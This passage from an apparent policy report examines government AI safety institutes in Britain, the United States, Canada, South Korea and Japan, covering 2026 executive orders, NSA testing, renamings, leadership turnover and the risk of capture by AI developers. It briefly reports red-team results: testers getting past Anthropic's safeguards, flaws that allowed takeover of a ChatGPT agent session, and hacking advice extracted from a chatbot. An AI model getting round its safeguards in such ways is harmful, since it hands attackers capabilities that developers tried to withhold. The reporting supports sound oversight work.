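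Within days, CNBC reported that the government would also use Gold Eagle to approve which organisations could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's best hacking models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The companies had each been choosing these organisations themselves, through Project Glasswing and Daybreak respectively. A White House official responded that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation was voluntary.

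The order supports the official's account, since it covers the clearinghouse and the choice of partners separately and describes the choice as a collaboration. But so soon after the June export controls, Anthropic would probably have treated a request to approve its list as an instruction. A hospital group left off the list doesn't get early access, so it has to wait for others to find and report the flaws in its software. Without published criteria, it also can't find out how to qualify.

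### The halt to the centre's public reports

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order ("White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow"). Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo ("White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time"). The reason for the pause was concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was expected to continue testing internally, but some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre already did.

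A senator from the president's own party objected to the instruction. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked that the centre's research be published "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings helped other researchers and that the centre's reports had warned companies about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

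Two reports on Chinese models still came out during the pause. NIST released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the centre published its joint report with AISI on Kimi K3 the same month. If the restriction applied mainly to American models, the public would learn much less about their weaknesses than about those of foreign models, even though most Americans use domestic ones. ABC News reported that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research.

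### What is left for the US centre

Executive Order 14409 does not mention the centre. It requires the agencies designing the benchmark and the voluntary framework to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. It does not require the NSA director to consult either official when making the determination.

| Task | Lead | Formal role for NIST or the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Classified cyber benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | NIST is consulted |
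| Determining what counts as a covered model | NSA director | None specified |
| Voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with developers | NIST is consulted |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, with CISA and the defence department | None specified |
| Unclassified testing for national security risks | The centre | Leads, under voluntary agreements |
| Assessing foreign models | The centre | Leads |
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | NIST and the centre | Lead |

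The centre therefore no longer leads on hacking, the most urgent question, but it has kept its agreements with developers and its other testing. Biological and chemical risks may become its most distinctive work, because the order's benchmark covers only cyber abilities. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to developers, published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge models' chemistry risks. It was Scale's first benchmark from its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

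The new arrangement may not last either. In early October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. The June order had made CISA one of three lead agencies, but CISA had no visible part in the new force, as Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

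### What governments gain and lose from secret testing

Unlike the centre, the NSA can compare a model's attacks with those of foreign intelligence services, test the model against classified networks and warn military commanders the same day. Companies also have strong reasons to cooperate with it. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "we want access to all the models", but he would not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased one. Defense One noted that his remarks didn't establish that the new testing programme was operating.

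The NSA also wants to use the models it evaluates. It has been trying out a version of Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. An agency that finds a model valuable for attacks might want to keep it from others for longer than public safety requires, or it might play down the danger to keep a useful supplier in business. Even if the NSA does neither, this conflict of interest matters because outsiders can't check its reasons.

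The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the threshold is badly chosen, no outside expert is in a position to notice. The group proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, assess models against the standard, while government agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

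The proposal is practical because these centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings and don't rely on AI developers for money. But they depend on the defence department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to catch technical mistakes but less likely to challenge the NSA's interests. Publishing the partner criteria would be easier and would reveal almost nothing to an attacker.

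Zero Energy shows the value of outside checks. AISI published its setup error, so readers can discount the result accordingly. A similar error in a classified benchmark could leave the threshold in the wrong place for months. A government can keep the questions secret and still publish the number of models tested, the kinds of task and the known faults.

Closer ties to security agencies also affect which harms get attention. Encouraging suicidal users or giving worse medical advice to women could not make a model a covered frontier model under the order, because neither fault involves hacking. The centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", so those harms are left to other agencies or go unaddressed.

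The British experience suggests that this narrowing is a choice. AISI works closely with GCHQ, but its researchers also helped lead a study of almost 77,000 people, published in December 2025, on how chatbots change political opinions. AISI could publish the methods and results because they contained no military secrets. An institute can work with intelligence agencies on the few subjects that require it and do the rest openly, as long as its own budget and managers allow it.

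## Changes of government, new names and new directors

A new government can easily change an institute's budget and managers. Since 2023, voters in Britain, the United States and South Korea have put a different party in power, while Canada and Japan have changed prime ministers within the same party. All five countries still had an institute in early December 2026. Most of the institutes kept their work and received more funding, but the US centre has been renamed twice and has had several directors.

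### Labour inherits AISI

AISI was eight months old when the Conservatives lost the general election of 4 July 2024. It was closely associated with Rishi Sunak, and within about a month the new Labour ministers had shelved £1.3 billion of computing schemes promised by his government, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying the money had never been set aside. But they kept AISI and its chair, Ian Hogarth. AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the election, and it tested the upgraded version and OpenAI's o1 afterwards.

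The handover was easy because Labour had promised stricter AI regulation than the Conservatives wanted. Labour was planning binding rules, so it had good reason to keep the officials who could test the models.

By early 2025 ministers were putting more weight on economic growth. On 14 February Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a copy of the announcement published by the defence trade body ADS, states that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". This doesn't quite fit with Kyle's statement in the same text that its work "won't change".

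Bias had been on AISI's original list of subjects, so the remit did shrink, but this probably had little effect on its testing. The results AISI published from five models in May 2024 covered hacking, chemistry and biology, agents and safeguards. Hogarth said the focus had been on security from the start. The announcement also added a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. One of the team's first subjects was how to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

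Days before AISI dropped "safety" from its name, Britain had refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI at the Paris summit. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* presented the two decisions as a hint that Britain would follow the United States towards innovation with little regulation. This prediction was right about legislation, since the promised AI bill never appeared, but less accurate about AISI's research. Within a year of the name change, AISI had started an international fund for alignment research and helped lead a large study of political persuasion by chatbots, a subject that has little to do with weapons or crime.

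In July 2026 AISI also lost the ministry that had housed it from the start, and moved to the Cabinet Office. Its position improved that autumn. The prime minister gave a UN speech on AI standards on 22 September, and the best-practice programme and the promise of £120 million followed. Two governments of different parties have now given AISI more work and more money, but neither has given it any legal powers.

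### The US institute loses its founding order

The US institute lost most of its assigned tasks when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It could stay open because its work rested on authority that Congress had given NIST. But its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February, and the American delegation to the Paris summit that month reportedly included nobody from the institute.

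The new administration changed the institute's priorities before it changed the name. In March WIRED reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a revised agreement, which no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. Britain had dropped bias from its institute's priorities a month earlier, while the American government still used the term but with a different meaning.

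In early June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden AI Safety Institute to create new innovation centre* (2025) described this as a complete overhaul. Lutnick encouraged that reading by complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security, although the institute had never had the power to censor or regulate anyone.

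The slides that NIST (2025) showed its advisory committee a week later describe a much smaller change. The centre would stay inside NIST, work with the agency's other AI programmes and serve as industry's main point of contact for testing. It also gained the job of opposing foreign regulation of American companies. The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place, and the centre tested GPT-5 before its release that summer. A developer dealing with the centre's engineers may not have noticed much difference apart from the new name.

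The same slides suggest that NIST itself was unsettled. It had an acting director, and six of the seven other officials listed under leadership changes were also acting.

### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. The job lasted a few days at most. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources familiar with the matter who said that the department picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. The accounts differ on whether Burns ever became director.

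Neither version includes any complaint about Burns's work, which had barely begun. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. If the Post's account is right, the White House removed the head of a technical body because of a former employer that was public knowledge before the appointment. That would also make the job harder to fill, since many people who know how to test frontier models learned at a handful of companies.

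The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, although the department's April statement, as Mitchell quotes it, simply called Fall the centre's "next Director". In October CSIS (2026), a Washington think tank, announced that Fall had joined it as a vice president.

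Arvind Raman has been acting director since July. He is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University and became director of NIST on 30 June. In July the Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent head within weeks, but it still had not named one by 8 November, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. No news of an appointment had appeared by early December.

Work continued after each director left. On 5 May, weeks after Burns's removal, the centre signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Engineers can run tests without a permanent director, but an acting director who also runs a large agency has a harder time recruiting senior scientists or refusing an unreasonable request from the White House.

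### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 Trump suggested to the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, and that the order that followed mentions no other consultation.

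The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 29 September, told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants were exempt. By the afternoon of 30 September, NIST had retitled its general AI page, which dates from 2017, "Super intelligence". By 12 October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

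The order defines "super intelligence" as anything federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, including a bank's software for scoring loan applications. Developers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. Readers who see "SI" in the centre's reports therefore have to work out from the context which meaning applies.

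Trump also gave the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition to Congress. In the meantime, agencies have applied the order unevenly. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms on the same State Department page, and "AI" in the titles of six of the 12 science projects that the Energy Department announced as work on super intelligence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

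The 2026 renaming came with no announced change to the centre's duties. It is the clearest case of a renaming unrelated to the institute's work, because the same order applied to every department.

### Who gives the US centre its instructions

The more important change in 2026 was in who directs the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Lutnick invited two White House officials, Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it in about April, the month Burns was removed. By 12 October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

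A week earlier, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, had also taken over the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Formally, the centre still reports to Raman and Lutnick.

The Associated Press story in November also reported that the White House arrangement was informal, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The arrangement may be the plan The Information described or a weaker version of it. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

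Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might politicise the centre's decisions, or that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events so far support the critics more. Cairncross was reportedly involved in the June pause on public reports, and the centre's budget had not grown by November. None of this shows that anyone has changed a test result.

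AISI also moved closer to the head of government in 2026, when it joined the Cabinet Office. But the British government announced the move, and a named minister answers for AISI in Parliament. An informal request leaves much less of a written record, so it would be harder for a congressional committee to find out who told the centre to do what.

### What the next Congress might do

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but they have not agreed a plan for the centre. The clearest promise so far, about its name, came in early December, when Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said Congress would not use "SI" for artificial intelligence unless it meant a frontier model at or near true superintelligence.

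A law establishing the centre would probably rename it again. Jay Obernolte's June 2026 bill calls it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would bring back the initials CAISI, though the S would stand for a different word. If Obernolte, a Republican, has to reintroduce the bill next year, his party will be in the minority, but Democrats on the science committee have already voted for it.

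Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has already called for a federal role in testing. Any bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. The new majority can more easily demand documents about Burns's removal and the White House's instructions through its committee chairs, and press for more money in annual budget negotiations. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why the centre's reports had stopped.

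### Canada, South Korea and Japan

Canada launched its institute in November 2024, four months before Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister. Carney, also a Liberal, won an election in April 2025 and appointed the country's first minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon. Solomon said early on that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, but the change of leader did the institute little harm. Its first research grants went out in June 2025, and it was promised a second C$50 million a year later.

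South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024, six days before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The National Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December and passed the AI Basic Act, which includes an article on the institute, on 26 December. Lee Jae-myung, from the rival party, won the presidency in June 2025. His party had held a majority in the assembly when the act passed, so he inherited an institute that his own side had voted for.

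Japan has had three prime ministers since J-AISI opened under Fumio Kishida in February 2024, all from the Liberal Democratic Party. Akiko Murakami has been the institute's director under all three. The third, Sanae Takaichi, took office in October 2025 and made the most difference to the institute, through the target of 200 staff.

| Institute | Change of power | Name and remit afterwards | Money | Work |
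|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Conservatives to Labour, July 2024 | Renamed once; bias dropped, crime team added | £66 million a year, with £120 million more promised | Testing before release continued |
| US centre | Biden to Trump, January 2025 | Renamed twice; opposing foreign regulation added | About $10 million a year | Testing continued; most public reports stopped in June 2026 |
| Canadian institute | Trudeau to Carney, March 2025 | Same name; testing emphasised from 2026 | C$50 million more promised | Research grants began |
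| South Korean institute | Yoon to Lee, June 2025 | Same name; tasks written into law | Not known | Evaluations of released models |
| J-AISI | Kishida to Ishiba, 2024; Ishiba to Takaichi, 2025 | Same name; frontier testing added | ¥8.8 billion in the 2025 supplementary budget | Guides and tools; plans for frontier testing |

### Why did they survive?

The five cases give little support to the usual advice for protecting these institutes, which is to put them into law. Four of the institutes had no founding act when the government changed, and the South Korean act had passed but was not yet in force. A statute was evidently not necessary for survival, and the fate of the Office of Technology Assessment shows that it isn't sufficient either. A statute might still have helped the US centre in other ways. For instance, an act requiring the centre to publish its findings would have made the June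 2026 instruction much harder to give.

A well-established host seems to have mattered more in the United States than in Britain. The centre still had a place within NIST after Trump revoked Biden's order, and NIST's director could take over when Fall left. But NIST could not stop the White House from removing Burns or approaching the centre's staff directly. In Britain, AISI survived the break-up of its ministry without such protection.

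Support from AI companies is harder to judge. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, asked Congress to make the US institute permanent. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that most major developers had testing agreements with the centre by June 2026, and OpenAI later urged policymakers to give it more money. Companies with friends in the administration probably helped to keep it open in 2025, but they haven't yet got it a larger budget or a permanent director.

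The obvious rival explanation is that security agencies found the institutes useful. In Britain and the United States, this can't be separated from industry support, because security officials value an institute that can get unreleased models and test them well, and companies lend their models to an institute for much the same reason. NIST's standing is another possible explanation in the American case. Telling these explanations apart would require a case in which a hostile government came to power and the institute had the support of industry but not the security agencies, or the reverse.

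Canada and Japan can't provide that test, since the party that founded each institute stayed in power. South Korea comes closer, because the presidency changed parties. Its institute had no access to unreleased models at the time, and there is little sign that the intelligence services depended on it, so neither advantage seems essential. But Lee had no objection to the institute. With no closures to compare with the five institutes that survived, luck and low cost are also possible explanations.

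Being useful to the security agencies can also harm an institute. As models became better at hacking in the spring of 2026, testing them became important enough that the NSA and the White House wanted to control it. The US centre lost its lead role in the area where it had been most useful.

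## Independence from AI developers

In its report on Collin Burns's removal, The Washington Post said the White House had objected to Burns's past job at Anthropic. Whatever the motive, hiring from developers raises a fair question about independence. The institutes rely on the companies they test to supply models, many of their experts and some of their research partners, and an institute this dependent on a company may start to serve its interests.

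### What capture means for a body without powers

Researchers call this capture, and mostly study it in regulators. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a broad definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, in which capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That is too broad to be useful here, because a developer pointing out a bug in one of AISI's tests would count as capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, add that the result must put private welfare ahead of public welfare.

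AISI and the US centre don't regulate anyone, so if AI developers captured them, it would compromise their testing. They might pick tests that a company was likely to pass, understate a serious flaw or hold back a finding until after a launch. The company could then advertise the testing as proof that its model was safe.

Companies can influence officials without bribing them. Of the 17 experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, 15 named agenda-setting, in which companies shape what officials worry about. *Law Proofing the Future* lists conditions that make an industry prone to capture, and frontier AI meets all of them: fast innovation, companies that know far more than officials, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

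### Needing the next model

An institute that publishes a harsh report on a company's model may not get access to the next one. Testers who know this may soften their wording even if nobody threatens the institute. AISI's best protection is that it works with several developers, so a company that cut it off would have to explain why its competitors hadn't.

AISI says its "close collaborations" with companies give it privileged access to how they develop models. But *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star, found that AISI's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their top models. Companies may share some methods and keep the rest secret. AISI sometimes has to rely on a developer to explain the results of AISI's own tests.

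The US centre has an explicit duty to help the industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it companies' "primary point of contact" in government for testing, joint research and best practice, and NIST lists "driving voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of its agreements. This helps developers that would otherwise have to deal with ten agencies, and it may bring the centre more models to test. It also gives the centre a reason to keep companies happy, since they can stop cooperating. Even the June 2026 letter from Senator Budd's office, which defended the centre's public reports, praised the centre as a "trusted resource" for America's top AI innovators.

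The centre's place within the Commerce Department adds to the problem, because the department's main mission is to promote economic growth. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the Energy, War or State departments for this reason. Moving it to the War Department would remove the conflict with industry promotion but create one with military use.

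Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has punished an institute. Weeks after AISI published its report on the attacks by Mythos 5, Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 for testing, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). An outsider could reasonably have suspected retaliation until news of the White House's request came out two weeks later. AISI still published its unflattering evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra while its access was in doubt.

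### Where senior staff come from and where they go

People who join an institute from a developer may go easy on former colleagues, own shares in the company or share its view of which risks matter. People who hope to work for a developer later have a reason not to offend it. The table covers senior figures whose careers are public and draws largely on official biographies, such as NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* and the UK government's *Adam Beaumont*.

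| Person | Post | Earlier career | Known next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of AISI since 2023 | Technology investor, including in Anthropic | – |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director of AISI from September 2025 | Chief AI officer at GCHQ | – |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer of AISI | Led the governance team at OpenAI | – |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist of AISI | Led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind | Starting a non-profit for alignment research |
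| Chris Summerfield | Research director of AISI | DeepMind; University of Oxford | – |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US institute | White House economic adviser | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the US centre | OpenAI; founded a testing non-profit | – |
| Chris Fall | Director of the US centre, April–July 2026 | Energy Department | CSIS |

Four of the eight people in the table had worked for developers, but only Kelly is known to have joined one afterwards. Her move is the most awkward in the table because she oversaw the US institute's first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic (Insurance Journal, 2025). Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* now lists her as Anthropic's head of Beneficial Deployments. There is no public sign that she favoured the company. NIST announced both agreements on the same day and described them in the same terms.

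American law restricts what former officials can do more than where they can work. It permanently bars them from representing a company before the government on a specific agreement they personally worked on, and the most senior may not lobby their old agency for a year. Officials negotiating a job with a company must also stay out of matters affecting it. None of these rules would stop a former director from privately advising Anthropic on how government testers think.

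British civil servants must seek approval for some outside jobs for up to two years after they leave, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. The Civil Service Commission has advised on the most senior cases since October 2025. *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules* (Markson, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission began its first audit of how departments apply the rules to staff below director general. Most of AISI's researchers are below that grade, so until then their own department applied the rules to them without this outside check.

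Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, also became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The government's appointments watchdog told him not to lobby the government on the companies' behalf, and he said he would give the pay to charity.

Hogarth's conflict of interest is the best documented. He was an early backer of Anthropic, and when he became chair in June 2023 he agreed with the science ministry's top official to sell his shares. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he gave up his holdings in Anthropic and two other AI companies within the taskforce's scope, Conjecture and Lakera, at prices calculated as of that month, so he could not profit from any later rise in their value. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a company outside the scope, and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. Anthropic's value rose from about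 $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in May 2026, so he probably gave up a very large gain, even allowing for the new shares the company issued.

Hogarth also agreed not to share inside information with his other businesses and to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had a stake in. He remains a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but takes no part in its decisions on companies directly within AISI's scope. The agreement includes an exception for cases where he is only a passive minority investor in a fund. These rules are strong on financial interests but do little about friendships or habits of thought, which are harder to declare.

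Less is public about the rest of the staff. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people, including the heads of testing and alignment, whom AISI appointed outside open competition between April and October 2025. All the appointments were for 24 months. Someone on a two-year contract will soon need another job, and the companies whose models they test are obvious employers.

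The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the safeguards on these appointments, which include several interviews, regular reports to the commission and publication of senior names. These safeguards make it harder for AISI staff to hire friends, but the published list doesn't give anyone's last employer or shareholdings. Civil servants generally may not take part in decisions that could affect their own investments, so AISI should already know about such holdings. An anonymous summary would let outsiders see how often its testers have to withdraw from decisions.

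Irving's career shows both the risk and the benefit of hiring from a developer. Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and joined AISI the following April. In the essay *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls advising, within days of starting, on the wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that Google and other developers made that May. Someone who had recently worked for one signatory was therefore helping to draft promises for all of them. But the job was to get the technical details right, and hardly anyone else in government could have done it.

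Irving also writes of arriving with "AI lab blinders", convinced that most good safety research had to happen inside companies. Irving now thinks this was wrong, and that groupthink and shared culture limit companies' safety teams to a fairly narrow set of strategies. This suggests that people can lose a developer's outlook after they leave, though Irving, who went on to found an independent research organisation, is not a typical case.

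### Research partners and shared money

In joint research, an institute works with a company whose models it also evaluates. A scientist who needs Google DeepMind's data for a future paper may hesitate to criticise its models, and an institute may drift towards topics that its partner prefers. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) gives the company's list of topics for the December 2025 research agreement: the monitoring of models' written reasoning, the social and emotional effects of models, and their impact on the economy.

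An earlier joint paper on monitoring reasoning, which also involved OpenAI and Anthropic, recommended that developers consider how their training choices affect outsiders' ability to read a model's reasoning. Following that advice would limit how companies build models. But AISI needs the companies for some of its joint research, so falling out with them would hurt that work.

The science ministry's wider agreement with the company is more troubling, because a government that hopes to use Gemini in its schools has a reason to dislike bad test results for it. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) combines "priority technical access" to frontier models for AISI with plans to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum.

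The memorandum includes a safeguard for rival suppliers. Taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google DeepMind when it competes for contracts, and neither side intends to create a conflict of interest in future purchases. But the memorandum contains nothing to keep AISI's testers apart from the people negotiating over Gemini, or from colleagues who write papers with the company. It runs for 36 months and isn't legally binding.

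AISI also raises money from companies it tests. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers of its Alignment Project in 2025, and OpenAI pledged £5.6 million in February 2026. The money goes to outside researchers, while taxpayers fund AISI's own work, so no developer pays for its own evaluation. AISI leads the project and other governments contribute, which limits any one company's influence. The risk of company influence would grow if companies' contributions became large compared with public funding.

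### Who decides what the public sees

A developer that sees findings before publication can correct errors and ask the institute to remove details that would help an attacker, but it may also press for softer wording or a delayed release. Neither the Google DeepMind memorandum nor NIST's announcement of its May 2026 agreements specifies who can delay or edit findings.

AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had until then shared results mainly within government and with AI companies. The trends report drew on more than 30 models but, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes, presented combined results.

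Institutes have a good reason not to publish each model's results, because naming the model with the weakest safeguards would help attackers choose a target. That reason no longer applies once the developer has fixed the flaw. Security researchers often give a company a deadline to fix a flaw and then publish the details. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. An institute could adopt a similar rule, with exceptions for findings related to weapons.

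In the United States, the strongest known pressure on publication came from the government, which paused the centre's public reports in June 2026. NIST's recent evaluation announcements name only Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. American developers benefit when only foreign competitors' weaknesses are published, but that doesn't show they asked for it. The confidentiality clause in Obernolte's June bill would give companies a formal say over publication.

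### When findings hurt a developer

AISI has published damaging findings about companies it depends on. Its August 2026 incident report named the Anthropic and OpenAI models involved, and the trade press covered it under headlines such as MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*. The report was at least as embarrassing for AISI, so a captured institute would have had reason to withhold it to protect both the companies and itself.

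Private findings have also led to changes. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 government testers found a way around Anthropic's safeguards so serious that the company rebuilt the safeguards' whole architecture instead of patching the flaw. The same year, OpenAI credited the US centre with finding two flaws that together could have let an attacker take over a session of its ChatGPT agent, and said it had fixed them within one business day. The Star reported that in spring 2026 AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and passed on the results.

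These cases are good evidence that the testers look hard for flaws, but weaker evidence that they are independent, because neither company is known to have resisted the changes. Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to know about the flaws, and fixing them was good for business. A stronger test of independence would be a finding that a company disputed, or one that it could only address by delaying a profitable launch. If such disputes have happened, they have not been made public.

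Transformer reported that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by the US centre. The centre may have been less thorough, or it may have passed its findings to security agencies. It may also have had less time, because its budget and staff are much smaller than AISI's.

### The critics and the reply

When AISI dropped bias from its remit in February 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that the "pared back approach" risked leaving many harms to people and society unaddressed. Narrowing an institute's agenda is one way developers could capture it, and they may well prefer that it test for bioweapons risks rather than discrimination. But Birtwistle was criticising the government's priorities, and there is no public evidence that a company asked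 for the change. AISI has since studied political persuasion, a subject awkward for every chatbot company.

The academic paper *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, argues more broadly that the industry has gained unprecedented economic, political and social power, and its subtitle refers to "government complicity". National Review made a similar charge from the right in 2024, when developers lobbied Congress to put the US institute into law. Its article *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* called the lobbying "classic regulatory capture" and accused the developers of choosing their own regulators.

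The institute wasn't a regulator, which weakens National Review's version of the argument. A better version is that a company expecting some oversight has good reason to support a friendly tester with no powers, hoping legislators will decide that is enough. Supporting the institute doesn't prove this motive, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both since proposed mandatory testing.

The usual defence of working closely with developers is that governments can't otherwise get expertise or access. Araujo and colleagues warn institutes about capture, but consider collaboration with companies essential for testing the most advanced models, especially during development. Anthropic similarly said, after its safeguards failed, that deeper access lets government testers find more sophisticated flaws. The people who can use that access mostly learned their skills at developers or work in a job market where,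 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, companies can take someone from application to first day in a week.

This is a convincing defence of hiring from OpenAI and accepting early access, but it doesn't justify secrecy about either. AISI could publish how often staff recuse themselves, set a deadline for naming flawed models and keep its testers out of commercial negotiations without losing any experts. Companies might object to the deadline, and the strength of their objections would be informative.

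### Telling capture from cooperation

An institute captured by AI companies and one that only cooperates with them would both sign agreements, employ former company staff and thank companies in public, so these behaviors can't distinguish the two. Disagreements between an institute and a company are more informative. An investigator could compare the draft report an institute sent to a company with the published version. Correcting numbers and removing attack instructions would be normal, but softening a conclusion without new evidence would suggest capture. Records of when testers advised a company to delay a launch, and what the company did, would also help.

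Another check would be to run the same tests on models from companies that cooperate with the institute and companies that don't. Outside experts could rate how serious each result was without knowing whose model produced it. If the institute consistently used gentler language than the experts' ratings justified for OpenAI and harsher language for Z.ai, it would be favouring OpenAI, but it would be hard to tell whether the bias was towards partners or towards allied countries.

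Staff records could show whether people who later joined a developer had tested its models and judged them more favorably than their colleagues did. Access records could show whether developers took longer to provide models after a critical report. There are only about five leading American developers and a few dozen senior testers, so either pattern might take years to appear, and events such as the White House's request would obscure it.

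Most of these records are confidential, so journalists and academics can't do the checks. The National Audit Office already has a legal right to see government departments' papers and could examine AISI's records without publishing companies' secrets. In the United States, the Commerce Department's inspector general or Congress's auditors could do the same for the centre.

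## Judging whether an institute works

Auditors could use an institute's records to check whether it is too lenient with the companies it tests. They would also have to find out whether its work makes anyone safer, because an impartial institute can still achieve very little.

### Four steps from money to safety

An assessment can follow an institute's work through four steps: the resources it gets, the outputs it produces, what developers and governments do differently as a result, and how far risk falls. Each step depends on the one before but doesn't guarantee the next. For example, AISI needs testers to find a flaw in a model, but finding the flaw doesn't reduce risk until the developer fixes it.

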